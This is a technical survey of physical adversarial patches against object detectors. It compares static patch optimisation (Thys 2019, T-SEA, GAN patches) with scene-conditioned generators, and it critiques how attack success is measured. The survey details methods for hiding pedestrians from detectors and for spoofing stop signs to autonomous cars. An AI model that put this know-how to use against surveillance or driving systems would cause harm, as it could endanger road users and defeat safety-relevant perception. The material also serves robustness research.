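# Real-time generators of physical adversarial patches against object detectors, compared with static patches

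## Object detectors, adversarial patches and how an attack is scored

An adversarial patch is a pattern confined to a limited area, printed on paper or cloth or shown on a screen, that causes a computer vision model to make mistakes when it comes into the camera's view. Much of the research concerns object detectors, the models that find people, cars or road signs in an image. Most patches are static, meaning that a researcher optimises one pattern in advance and uses it in every scene. *DynamicPAE* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a scene-conditioned generator, a neural network that receives a view of the current scene and outputs a patch for it. This takes about 12 milliseconds. Any claim that such a generator beats a static patch is based on scores, and papers often define scores with the same name differently.

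### What a detector returns

An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture, while an object detector returns a list in which each entry has a box around something in the image, a class such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a widely used family of detectors that produce the list in a single stage, fast enough for video. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that might hold an object in a first stage, then classifies and refines them in a second. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, report an earlier finding that two-stage detectors are harder to attack. They link this to features that each depend on a smaller part of the image, so that a local disturbance spreads less far.

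A detector's network produces many more candidate boxes than the detector reports. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of filtering them. Each candidate has an objectness score (how likely the box is to hold any object at all) and a score for every class. The final confidence is the objectness score multiplied by the class score, so an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" score of 0.8 give 0.72. The detector discards candidates whose confidence is below a threshold, then removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it too much. Some newer designs, such as the transformer-based DETR, don't use non-maximum suppression.

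The detector reports only objects whose confidence score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the software that acts on the list of detections receives a pedestrian scored at 0.51 but not one scored at 0.49. An attacker who wants to hide somebody therefore only has to push the confidence below the threshold, not down to zero.

### From adversarial examples to patches

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, state the classic version as a search for the smallest change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that alters the output of a model $f$:

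$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

The term $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change. With $p=0$ it counts the altered pixels, with $p=2$ it gives the Euclidean distance between the two images, and with $p=\infty$ it gives the largest change to any single pixel. Attacks that keep the largest change small may alter every pixel, but so slightly that a person notices nothing.

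That kind of attack suits somebody who can edit the image file. Somebody standing in the street cannot reach the camera's pixels and controls only a surface, such as a poster or a shirt. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, drew the consequence and gave up on invisibility. Their attack replaces one part of the image completely. If $M$ is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch area and 0 elsewhere, and $p$ is the pattern, the attacked image is

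$$x_{adv} = x \odot (1-M) + p \odot M$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Inside the mask the pixels may take any colour; outside it nothing changes. Brown and colleagues gave a practical reason for accepting a visible pattern: many systems run without a human checking each input, and a passer-by who does notice the patch may take it for art. The limit on area follows from the attacker's situation, and also from common sense, since a board that covers the whole person hides that person without any machine learning.

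Every result therefore needs to be reported with its patch size. Hu and colleagues set their patches at 0.04 to 0.06 relative to the person's bounding box, which they note is smaller than in earlier evaluations. *AdvScene* (2026), a study of how patches hold up across viewpoints, uses 20% of the target object by default. Success rates from two such set-ups are not directly comparable.

In the best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and a classifier labelled the image "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a sticker on the table, the same classifier labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence. They expected that an object detector would probably label only the sticker as a toaster, without changing its labels for the rest of the scene. That seems right for a patch lying beside an object. Later attacks avoided this limitation by putting the patch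 on the object itself and optimising it to lower that object's score. Thys and colleagues did this with people, in an attack covered by Nguyen and colleagues' survey.

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) divides the goals of attacks on detectors into object-vanishing, object-fabrication and object-mislabelling. To hide an object, the attacker lowers the objectness or class score of the boxes around it. To fabricate an object, the attacker raises the scores of boxes that contain no object. Mislabelling leaves the boxes in place and changes their classes. In an example from *TOG* (2020), which covers all three kinds of attack, the detector labels a person on a bicycle as a dog on a horse with high confidence. Most work on patches against person detectors aims to hide the person.

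### Gradients, access and transfer

To find a good pattern, the attacker first defines a loss, a number that falls as the attack improves. For hiding, it can simply be the confidence of the box on the target. Because a detector is a chain of differentiable operations, the attacker can compute how the loss would change if each pixel of the patch became slightly brighter or darker. These values together form the gradient with respect to the patch. Training a detector uses the same calculus to adjust the network's weights, but the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, moves any invalid colour back into the valid range, and repeats.

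All this requires access to the model's internals. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom et al., 2017) defines the white-box case as access to the model and its gradient. In the black-box case, the attacker either queries the model many times and observes its outputs, or optimises the patch on a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the real target. A patch's effect on a model it was not optimised for is called transfer. The main comparisons in *DynamicPAE* are white-box, which suits a test of how strong an attack can get but gives less evidence about an attacker who does not have the target model's weights.

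Nguyen and colleagues distinguish two degrees of transfer. In the first, the target differs from the substitute only in image resolution, training data or backbone (the part of the network that extracts features). In the second, the target uses another detection algorithm altogether, which they consider difficult to reach. Brown and colleagues tested transfer by training a patch on four classifiers and measuring its effect on a fifth. They also tried a printed patch on a commercial recognition app and saw an effect only when the patch filled a significant part of the picture. On radar images, *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports that patterns optimised on one YOLOv5 model also degraded the performance of larger YOLOv5 models and several YOLOv11 models, all in the YOLO family.

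A pattern optimised for a single fixed image usually stops working once the angle, distance or light changes. Athalye and colleagues answered this with expectation over transformation (EoT), which optimises the average result over many random changes; in the version that Brown and colleagues wrote for patches, the pattern is

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P\big(y^{*} \mid A(x,p,t,l)\big)\big]$$

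where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random images $x$, transformations $t$ (a rotation or rescaling, for example) and locations $l$, $A$ pastes the transformed patch into the image at that location, and $y^{*}$ is the label the attacker wants. Against a detector, one minimises the expected loss instead.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, so each optimisation step samples a few random transformations. The gradient therefore varies from step to step, which is a serious obstacle for generators. For a single object the method works well. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised texture and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints; a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs.

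### Precision, recall, AP and attack success rate

Scoring a detector starts with deciding when a predicted box is correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU): the area that the predicted and the true box share, divided by the area that they cover together. A box with the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 normally counts as a true positive (TP). A box that matches nothing is a false positive (FP), and an object without a matching box is a false negative (FN). From these counts follow

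$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence cut-off usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall at all cut-offs, and a perfect score is 1. A lower AP under attack means a stronger attack.

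In most of the literature, AP50 means AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The choice of threshold can change the score considerably. The unattacked radar detector in the transfer test above scores 96.7% at a threshold of 0.5, but 69.1% when AP is averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

Attack success rate (ASR) is a narrower measure. Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the target's confidence falls below 0.5, and ASR is the share of targets for which that happens. An invented example shows how much ASR and AP can differ. A detector finds all five people in an image with confidence 0.9 each, and mistakes a lamp post for a sixth person with confidence 0.7. Each of the five people then puts on a patch that leaves the lamp post's score unchanged.

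| Situation | Confidence of the five people | Mean confidence | ASR at 0.5 | AP, cut-off 50% | AP, cut-off 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | all 0.9 | 0.90 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weak patch | all 0.55 | 0.55 | 0% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Slightly stronger patch | four at 0.55, one at 0.45 | 0.53 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.83 |

The weak patch lowers the detector's confidence by 39%, but ASR stays at zero because all five people still score above the 0.5 threshold. AP falls because the lamp post now scores higher than every person. Any threshold low enough to include a person also includes the lamp post, so precision cannot exceed five out of six. If the patch had lowered the five people's scores by a further 0.06, to 0.49, ASR would have been 100%. The weak patch's practical effect depends on conditions in the scene. On a clear day, a system with a threshold of 0.5 still detects everybody, but rain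 or distance could push their scores below it.

For this reason, some papers report confidence. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on defending aerial detectors, uses average confidence as its main measure of attack success and AP to measure the trade-off with false positives. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports the relative drop in objectness because duplicate removal and shifts in box position can also affect AP.

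The last row of the table raises a naming problem. Hu and colleagues use AP50 for an AP that ignores every box with a confidence below 50%, and AP01 for one that ignores only boxes below 1%. Both require an overlap of 0.5. In other papers the "50" in AP50 refers to the overlap, so Hu and colleagues' AP01 is probably closer to what others call AP50. The two measures differ even without an attack. On clean images from COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, the small YOLO model YOLOv5-s scores 0.790 on their AP50 and 0.876 on their AP01. With one of their generated patches, the scores fall to 0.225 and 0.420. The gap more than doubles, which suggests that the patch lowered the detector's confidence below 50% for many people without removing them from its output.

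A fall in AP can also overstate an attack's effect. Cao and colleagues show cases in which a patch splits the box on a pedestrian into several smaller ones, or shrinks it to the upper body. None of the resulting boxes overlaps the true one by half, so AP drops towards zero and the attack counts as a success under ASR, which they compute from the same matches. But a car that brakes for any box with a person in it would still brake. Cao and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the practical attack success rate, which counts an image as successfully attacked when it contains at least one person whom no predicted box touches.

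Detectors also miss people when there is no patch. *AdvScene* therefore reports only the failures beyond those that occur from the same viewpoint without a patch. A control patch also provides a baseline. In tests by Hu and colleagues on Inria, a set of pedestrian photographs, a patch of plain noise lowered the AP50 of a mid-sized YOLOv5 model from 0.920 to 0.837, so about eight points of any drop on that model may come from covering part of a person, whatever the pattern.

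## Static patches: one pattern for every scene

Because a static patch has to serve every scene, the attacker cannot search for the pattern that works best in one particular picture, and searches instead for the one that works best on average:

$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L_{det}\big(f(A(x,p,t))\big)\big] + \alpha\, L_{TV}(p)$$

Here $x$ is a photograph with people in it, $t$ is a random transformation, $A$ is the operation that pastes the transformed pattern $p$ into the photograph, and $f$ is the detector. The loss $L_{det}$ rises with the detector's confidence that a person is present. $L_{TV}$ measures how rough the pattern is, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The objective applies expectation over transformation to a detector and adds a smoothness term.

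The pattern that lowers the detector's average confidence the most does not always hide the most people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an even pattern lowers everybody's confidence from 0.9 to 0.52, while an uneven one lowers half of the people to 0.2 and leaves the other half at 0.9, for an average of 0.55. At a detection threshold of 0.5, the even pattern hides nobody and the uneven one hides half of its wearers.

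### The common pipeline

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) set out the procedure that most later work still follows. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which are all octagonal and mostly red, whereas people differ in clothing, size and posture and have no fixed spot for a patch. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of the 2019 procedure and adds one stage, so it can serve as a current worked example.

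The pattern starts as random noise. At every step the program makes a copy and randomly rotates it (by up to 20 degrees in the 2019 version), resizes it, shifts its brightness and contrast, and adds noise. These changes imitate what printing, lighting and filming do to a real patch. Each change must be differentiable so that the gradient can pass back through it to the pixels.

The program then pastes the changed copy onto people in photographs from the Inria set. To find the people, it runs the target detector on the untouched photographs and uses the resulting boxes, so nobody has to label the photographs. The patch always goes to the same place relative to the box, which makes it less effective elsewhere. When it failed in the digital tests of Thys and colleagues, it was usually away from the person's centre, where the optimisation had never placed it. Holding the printed patch in the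 right spot also seemed to matter a good deal.

Next the detector processes the patched photographs with its weights frozen. YOLOv2, the victim model in both papers, lays a grid over the image and proposes five boxes per grid cell, each with an objectness score and class scores. The loss for an image is the highest objectness among all $n$ boxes:

$$L_{obj} = \max(p_{obj,1},\, p_{obj,2},\, \dots,\, p_{obj,n})$$

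Thys and colleagues compared this loss with two alternatives, the score for the class "person" and the product of class score and objectness. They treated the detector's boxes on clean images as ground truth and measured recall at a confidence threshold of 0.4. Recall was 87% with a patch of plain noise, 78% with a patch that minimised the class score, 39% with one that minimised the product, and 26% with one that minimised objectness alone. Patches that lower the class score tend to make the detector classify the person as some other object. One of them looked like a teddy bear, and the detector's "teddy bear" score seemed to overpower its "person" score. Such a patch transfers less well to detectors whose training data contain no teddy bears.

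To this the program adds the smoothness term, total variation. If $h_{i,j}$ is the difference in colour between a pixel and the one beside it, and $v_{i,j}$ the difference between that pixel and the one below it, the term is

$$L_{TV}(p) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{h_{i,j}^{2} + v_{i,j}^{2}}$$

The sum is small when neighbouring pixels have similar colours and large when the pattern is speckled. Printers and cameras reproduce fine speckle badly, so an attack that relies on it tends to work only on the computer. The 2019 version also includes a non-printability score, which grows with the distance between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour a printer can produce. Bagley and colleagues show their patches on a screen and omit this score. When they removed it from the 2019 patch, the detector's AP under attack rose from 25% to 45%. A limit on colours should not strengthen a purely digital attack,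 so chance differences between optimisation runs may explain much of that gap.

Finally, an optimiser adjusts every pixel slightly to lower the total loss, and the loop repeats with new photographs and new random changes. After many passes through the image set, the attacker stops and keeps the pattern.

### A current case: patterns built from superpixels

Bagley and colleagues wanted patterns that still work from further away. When a patch covers fewer pixels of the image, resizing blends neighbouring colours and removes fine structure and any effect it had. Penalising total variation discourages fine structure but favours gradual colour transitions. Flat areas with hard edges should withstand shrinking better.

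They get such areas from SLIC, a clustering algorithm that groups pixels by similarity of colour and position and gives every pixel in a group, or superpixel, the group's mean colour. Earlier researchers had run SLIC once, before the optimisation. Bagley and colleagues run it at every step, which requires a gradient through the clustering. Let $C$ hold the original pixel colours and $\hat{C}$ the clustered ones. Let the matrix $\mathbf{A}$ have a 1 wherever pixel $i$ belongs to group $j$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $\Gamma$ be the diagonal matrix of one over each group's size. For each colour channel,

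$$\frac{\partial \hat{C}}{\partial C} = \mathbf{A}\,\Gamma\,\mathbf{A}^{\top}$$

They derive this with the implicit function theorem, which gives the derivative of an optimisation problem's solution without tracing every step that led to it. Because they hold group membership fixed, the result is the derivative of a mean, so the program averages the detector's gradient over each superpixel and applies that average to all the pixels in it. The borders between superpixels move only when the new colours lead SLIC to group the pixels differently at the next step.

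On Inria, counting detections on clean images as 100%, the 2019 patch lowers YOLOv2's AP to 25.0%, and two superpixel patches lower it to 22.2% and 16.3%. Clustering the pattern only after optimisation gives 30.6%, a weaker attack than with no clustering. The attack did not work well with fewer than about 1,000 superpixels, and adding more beyond that did not help. The two superpixel patches come from a sweep over many cluster counts and settings, so part of their lead may be due to choosing among more patterns.

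The superpixel patches beat the 2019 patch on most detectors that were not used in the optimisation. On YOLOv5s, however, the 2019 patch is stronger, lowering AP to 33%, compared with 38% and 44% for the superpixel patches. On the three larger YOLOv5 models and on Faster R-CNN, every patch leaves AP above 60%.

For the physical tests, Bagley and colleagues stood a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, so that every pattern appeared in the same place on the same figures. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away and from up to 45 degrees to the side, with a black screen and a noise pattern as controls. The superpixel patches lowered the detector's score more than the 2019 patch did at most distances and angles. The effect usually shrank with distance, but with sudden spikes. With real people, both kinds of patch failed in most of the rotated and shifted positions. Bagley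 and colleagues also ran physical tests against detectors they had not optimised for, and write that the results were not good enough to report.

### Repairs for other detectors, other cameras and moving cloth

A static pattern can fit one detector too closely to work well on others. One remedy is to optimise against several detectors at once, but this takes more time and requires having several. *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead uses one detector and makes variations of it. It compares patch optimisation to ordinary training, where a model has to generalise from its training images to new ones. The pattern corresponds to the model, and the photographs and the detector together correspond to the training data. An attacker with one detector therefore has only one example of a detector to train on.

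They widen that set in three ways. They crop, rotate and recolour the photographs mildly. They randomly strengthen or weaken parts of the detector itself, with a method called ShakeDrop. Many networks consist of blocks that add a correction $F(z)$ to their input $z$, and ShakeDrop multiplies the correction by a random factor:

$$z' = z + (\beta + a - \beta a)\,F(z)$$

The variable $\beta$ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and $a$ is a random number between 0 and 2. The block works normally when $\beta$ is 1, because the factor is then 1. When $\beta$ is 0, the factor is $a$, which scales the correction by anywhere from zero to double. The pattern is therefore trained against a slightly different detector at each step. They also cover a random square of the patch in most steps, so that the attack can't depend on a single area.

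For a patch optimised on YOLOv5, using all three of Huang and colleagues' measures lowered the mean AP of seven other detectors from 48.3% to 19.6%. Covering parts of the patch helped most on its own. Their YOLOv2 comparison separates the effect of the measures from that of two changes to the training schedule. The 2019 patch left the seven unseen detectors at a mean AP of 36.5%. Lowering the learning rate more gradually and training with a smaller patch reduced this to 16.6%, and adding the three measures reduced it to 9.2%. The two training changes therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the improvement. The results also depend heavily on the source model. A patch optimised on YOLOv3 with the full method left the other detectors at a mean AP of 40.3%. ShakeDrop can't be applied directly to transformer-based detectors, and the paper's only physical evidence is one demonstration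 with the patch on an iPad.

The usual random transformations also leave out the camera. Between the sensor and the image file sits an image signal processor (ISP), which turns raw sensor readings into a picture and adjusts its colours on the way. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, argue that neglecting this step makes attacks unstable and hard to reproduce. Their method, the Camera-Agnostic Patch (CAP), puts a neural network that imitates an ISP between the patched scene and the detector. Settings $\theta$ control how this network processes the picture. The patch optimiser then plays against an opponent that adjusts the settings to make the patch fail. In the notation used above, the game is roughly

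$$\min_{p}\;\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L_{det}\big(f(\mathrm{ISP}_{\theta}(A(x,p,t)))\big)\big]$$

Expectation over transformation prepares a pattern for typical conditions, whereas the patch by Wei and colleagues has to work with the least favourable processing that the opponent can find. They report that it hid people from detectors on two cameras and four smartphones, with T-SEA as the baseline on all six devices.

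Static patches can also fail when the clothes they are printed on distort. Rotating and resizing a flat square models a patch on a board fairly well, but *UV-Attack* (2025), a paper on attacks through clothing, points out that simple transformations and rigid 3D models cannot easily reproduce how clothes distort as people change posture. *AdvReal* (2025) therefore optimises the pattern jointly as a flat patch in photographs and as a texture on a 3D mesh, a surface built from small polygons that a program can light and view from any side. *AdvTiles* (2026) optimises both the design of small tiles and their layout on the garment. It varies viewpoint, distance and background using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and quickly renders new views of it. Both methods vary the conditions much more widely during optimisation, but the wearer still has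 one fixed print.

### Generative networks that produce a static patch

Some static patches are made with a generative network, usually a generative adversarial network (GAN), so they are easy to confuse with the output of a scene-conditioned generator. A GAN's generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector $z$, into an image. It learns to do this by competing with a second network that is trained to distinguish its images from real photographs.

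*Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021) describes patches designed to go unnoticed by people, such as a picture of a dog on a T-shirt. The method uses a GAN pretrained on photographs and keeps its weights fixed. It follows the pipeline described above, except that the gradient changes the GAN's input $z$ instead of the pixels. When the search ends, the attacker computes $p = G(z^{*})$ once and prints it. The network never receives a view of the scene where someone will wear the shirt. A scene-conditioned generator takes that view as its input, and training changes its weights.

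The search keeps every entry of $z$ between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, since the GAN produces realistic images only for vectors like those used in its training. A larger $\tau$ gives a stronger attack but a less realistic image. In a survey of 24 people, 67% found one of the GAN patches natural, against 8% for a patch by Thys and colleagues. The GAN patches were weaker attacks, though. The one optimised on YOLOv4-tiny lowered that model's mean AP to 8.7%, while the 2019 patch lowered it to 3.3%. On a shirt two metres from the camera, the patch cut the detector's recall from 100% to between 24% and 38% in three indoor settings and to about 44% in two outdoor ones.

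When Hu, Kung and colleagues tested the patch under rotation, shifting, creases, occlusion and blur together, mean AP rose from 8.7% to 63.4%, about the same as with a plain grey square. Including all these changes in the optimisation improved the result by only three points. They guess that the GAN's latent space contains too few images for any one of them to withstand all the changes. *DAP* (2024), a later attack on person detectors, makes the same criticism of GAN-based patches in general.

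In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023) search a GAN's latent space using only the detector's outputs, not its gradients. At each round they add different random noise vectors to the current latent vector $z$, generate a patch from each variant, and record how much each patch lowers the detector's scores. They then use a weighted average of the noise vectors to estimate the direction in which to move $z$. The search is practical because $z$ has 128 entries, while a patch of 256 by 256 pixels with three colours has 196,608 values. In their tests, minimising the product of objectness and class score worked better than minimising objectness alone, the reverse of what Thys and colleagues had found with gradients on YOLOv2. The result is again a universal patch that uses the same picture for all scenes.

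### Static patches in 2026

Researchers still publish new static methods, and two papers from April 2026 show what they add and how hard progress is to measure. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that attacking confidence alone lets the rest of the detector compensate. Their method, TriPatch, adds two terms to the confidence loss. One pushes predicted boxes away from the pedestrian's true position, and the other is meant to make duplicate removal delete the remaining boxes. As printed, though, this second term shrinks when the most confident boxes overlap less, which makes them more likely to survive duplicate removal. The term also includes the boxes' confidence scores, so any benefit may come from lowering those.

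The TriPatch paper's comparison shows TriPatch ahead of five older methods on all eight detectors, but its lead is much less clear when compared with the results in the original T-SEA paper. The table gives mean AP on Inria for patches optimised on the same model they attack. Both papers count the detections on clean images as 100%.

| Detector | T-SEA, as reported by Huang and colleagues | T-SEA, as reported by Yan and colleagues | TriPatch |
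|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| YOLOv3 | 5.76 | 14.17 | 11.98 |
| YOLOv4 | 4.22 | 23.08 | 18.87 |
| YOLOv5 | 1.37 | 8.76 | 6.19 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.08 | 31.16 | 28.40 |

On the original figures, T-SEA beats TriPatch on four of the five detectors. The set-ups differ, since Yan and colleagues feed the detectors larger images and optimise for 25 passes through the data, compared with up to 1,000 in the older work. But the identical 1.73 in the first row suggests that their comparison mixes copied scores with new ones. Their score for the 2019 patch on Faster R-CNN, 39.41, also matches a figure in the GAN patch paper for a patch optimised on YOLO, so they compare a transfer score with TriPatch's score on its own training model.

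In physical tests, Yan and colleagues had volunteers wear a 24 cm square patch at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera. They describe 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance, though Bagley and colleagues started their tests at 2 metres.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimise one pattern against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight of each detector's loss as they go. On COCO images their patch, AdvAD, lowers mean AP across three detectors to 28.3%, compared with 54.2% for a grey square. SSD, a one-stage detector outside the YOLO family, is the only one of the three not used in the optimisation, and its AP is 32.1% with AdvAD, against 37.5% with the 2019 patch. The adaptive weighting contributes little. Removing it weakens the attack by 0.1 to 0.4 points, whereas removing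 the total variation term weakens it by 8.5 points on Faster R-CNN. Zhu and colleagues show pictures of their simulator and street trials but give no success rates.

In the same comparison, the 2019 patch beats T-SEA on COCO, with a mean of 32.1% against 34.2%, and on a second image collection. Huang and colleagues found the opposite on COCO pictures of people. The ranking of static methods thus depends on who runs the test and how carefully they tune the older methods. A paper that reports a generator beating a static patch may have used a poorly tuned version of the patch.

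## What "dynamic" means, and what seeing the scene can gain

Several papers call their adversarial patches dynamic, but the patches work in very different ways, and some never change. Hu and colleagues use the word only for patches that a system generates in real time from a view of the current scene. By their account, earlier attacks fell short of this. Some adjusted only a patch's position, some optimised in the lab a separate pattern for each group of similar scenes, and some produced a pattern that withstands changing conditions without responding to them.

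Four kinds of method are called "dynamic". They differ in what the attacker stores in advance, what a computer calculates during use, and what the attacker has to observe.

| Method | Stored in advance | Computed during use | Observed during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch trained to survive movement | One pattern | Nothing | Nothing |
| Switched set of patches | A few patterns, each for one range of angles or distances or one type of surroundings | A choice among them | Which of those conditions holds now |
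| Re-optimisation for each image | An optimisation program | A new pattern, over many steps | The image, and the detector's gradients or scores |
| Scene-conditioned generator | A trained network | A new pattern, in one forward pass | A view of the scene, usually incomplete |

### A fixed patch for a moving wearer

In *DAP*, the word "dynamic" refers to the person who wears the patch. A T-shirt creases as its wearer walks and turns, so the method adds simulated creases to the random changes of expectation over transformation. For each crease, the program picks a random point on the patch and a direction, and shifts pixels along that direction. A pixel at distance $d$ from the line of the crease moves by the full shift multiplied by

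$$m = 1 - \frac{d^{2}}{w^{2}+h^{2}}$$

where $w$ and $h$ are the patch's width and height. On a square patch, a pixel half a patch-width from the line still moves by 87.5% of the full shift, so the formula seems to describe a gentle stretch better than a sharp fold. All of this happens before printing. The result is one picture, of a dog for example, that stays the same whatever the wearer does.

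Simulated cloth deformation raised the mean AP of YOLOv3-tiny, a small YOLO model, from 6.54% to 15.44% with the *DAP* patch and from 10.0% to 69.2% with the GAN-based patch of Hu, Kung and colleagues. The GAN patch was also weaker under deformation on the three other detectors. However, the same two *DAP* scores appear in a separate test of patch size, for patches at 0.6 and 0.5 of the person's size, so the rise with *DAP* may come partly from a smaller patch. In the physical test, one person moved about roughly three metres from a camera and sometimes hid the patch with a hand. The patch was visible in 92% of the frames in which the detector missed the person. This share is not a success rate, because it also grows when the wearer leaves the patch uncovered for longer.

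*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) uses "dynamic" to describe people who carry the pattern past a car. In the CARLA driving simulator, two pedestrians each wear half of a picture that a detector misidentifies as a stop sign, and they walk alongside the car to keep the picture in view. The car came to a full stop in up to half of the runs, but it never stopped when the pedestrians stood still. The pattern was identical in both conditions, so the difference must come from the movement, most plausibly because the false sign stays in view longer.

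### Switching between ready-made patches

An attacker who can display a pattern on a screen can prepare several and switch between them. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, attached flat screens to a car and optimised separate patterns for different camera angles. Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, put a small screen on the side of a robot car and prepared three patterns for different distances. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, worked with infrared cameras, which record heat radiation. Their patch has 24 cells whose emissivity (how strongly a surface radiates at a given temperature) can change on command, and they prepared one pattern for open country and one for cities.

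Such a system only has to know which of two or three conditions holds, and choosing a pattern takes almost no computing. Chahe and colleagues identified the condition with Lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. Hoory and colleagues used no sensor and switched the patterns by hand as they filmed, and Chen and colleagues list automatic sensing of the surroundings as future work. The results from Hoory and Chen therefore assume that the condition is always identified correctly.

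### A new optimisation for every image

Running projected gradient descent separately on every image produces a patch adapted to each scene, so Hu and colleagues include this method in their comparison. It is too slow for physical use. On YOLOv5-s, it took almost five minutes for a batch of 32 images, compared with less than a tenth of a second for their generator. The method also requires the exact image that the detector will process, which a physical attacker usually doesn't have because the attacker's own camera captures the scene from a different position and slightly earlier.

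*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, a method that uses no gradients. It repeatedly sends the detector an image with a trial patch and reads the confidence scores. It learns where in the image a patch tends to lower the score and tries those places more often. It improves the pattern with the random-noise search that Lapid and colleagues used, applied to the patch's pixels instead of a GAN's latent vector. The patch starts small and grows only when progress stalls.

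An attack counts as a success if the detector's confidence in the image's original top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower. This is stricter than the usual threshold of 0.5. PatchBandit met this criterion on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. On YOLOv5, the median patch covered 8.3% of the image.

It is less clear how many queries PatchBandit needs. One table gives a median of 1,079 per image on YOLOv5, and another gives 49 for the same configuration. MohajerAnsari and colleagues claim a saving of more than three orders of magnitude over the method of Lapid and colleagues, which took about 110,000 queries. That is true of the lower figure, but at 1,079 queries the saving is about a hundredfold. The comparison also leaves out that Lapid and colleagues' method makes its queries once, for a universal patch,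 while PatchBandit makes new queries for every image. At 1,079 queries per image, PatchBandit's total reaches 110,000 after about a hundred images.

For a physical trial, MohajerAnsari and colleagues printed one pattern for a bottle. Across four conditions, YOLOv5 gave the bottle the wrong class twice and the wrong box twice. The printed pattern could not change, though, so the trial tested a static patch.

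### A network that answers each observation

A scene-conditioned generator moves the slow optimisation to the training stage. With $x$ for the state of the scene, $o$ for the attacker's observation of it, $t$ for the random transformation and $f$ for the detector, the problem that Hu and colleagues define is

$$\text{find } G \text{ such that } f\big(x \oplus (G(o),\, t)\big) \in Y_{adv}$$

where $\oplus$ places the patch in the scene and $Y_{adv}$ is the set of outputs that count as a successful attack. The definition allows $G$ to be a network or a step-by-step algorithm; only the requirement of real-time output favours the network. The detector receives the whole scene $x$ after the transformation $t$, while $G$ receives only $o$, which holds limited information about both. An attacker's camera may show a pedestrian's clothing and the street behind, for example, but not the exact angle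 from which the victim's camera sees them.

Speed matters because the scene changes after the generator observes it. A car at 50 km/h travels about 17 cm in the 12 milliseconds the generator needs to make one patch, and about 14 metres in a second. The 12 milliseconds don't include capturing the scene or refreshing the display.

### The most that an observation can gain

Let $\ell(p,s)$ be the loss of patch $p$ in scene $s$, such as the detector's confidence averaged over the random transformations. A static attacker chooses one patch for all scenes. An attacker who sees $o$ can choose the patch with the lowest average loss among the scenes that fit $o$. Then

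$$\min_{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\ell(p,s)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\min_{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\ell(p,s)\mid o\big]\Big]$$

The left side is the loss of the best single patch, and the right side is the average of the best losses given each observation. The inequality holds because an attacker who sees $o$ can ignore it and use the best single patch every time, so a best response to $o$ cannot do worse. Decision theorists call the difference between the two sides the value of information. It is zero when the same patch is best whatever the attacker sees.

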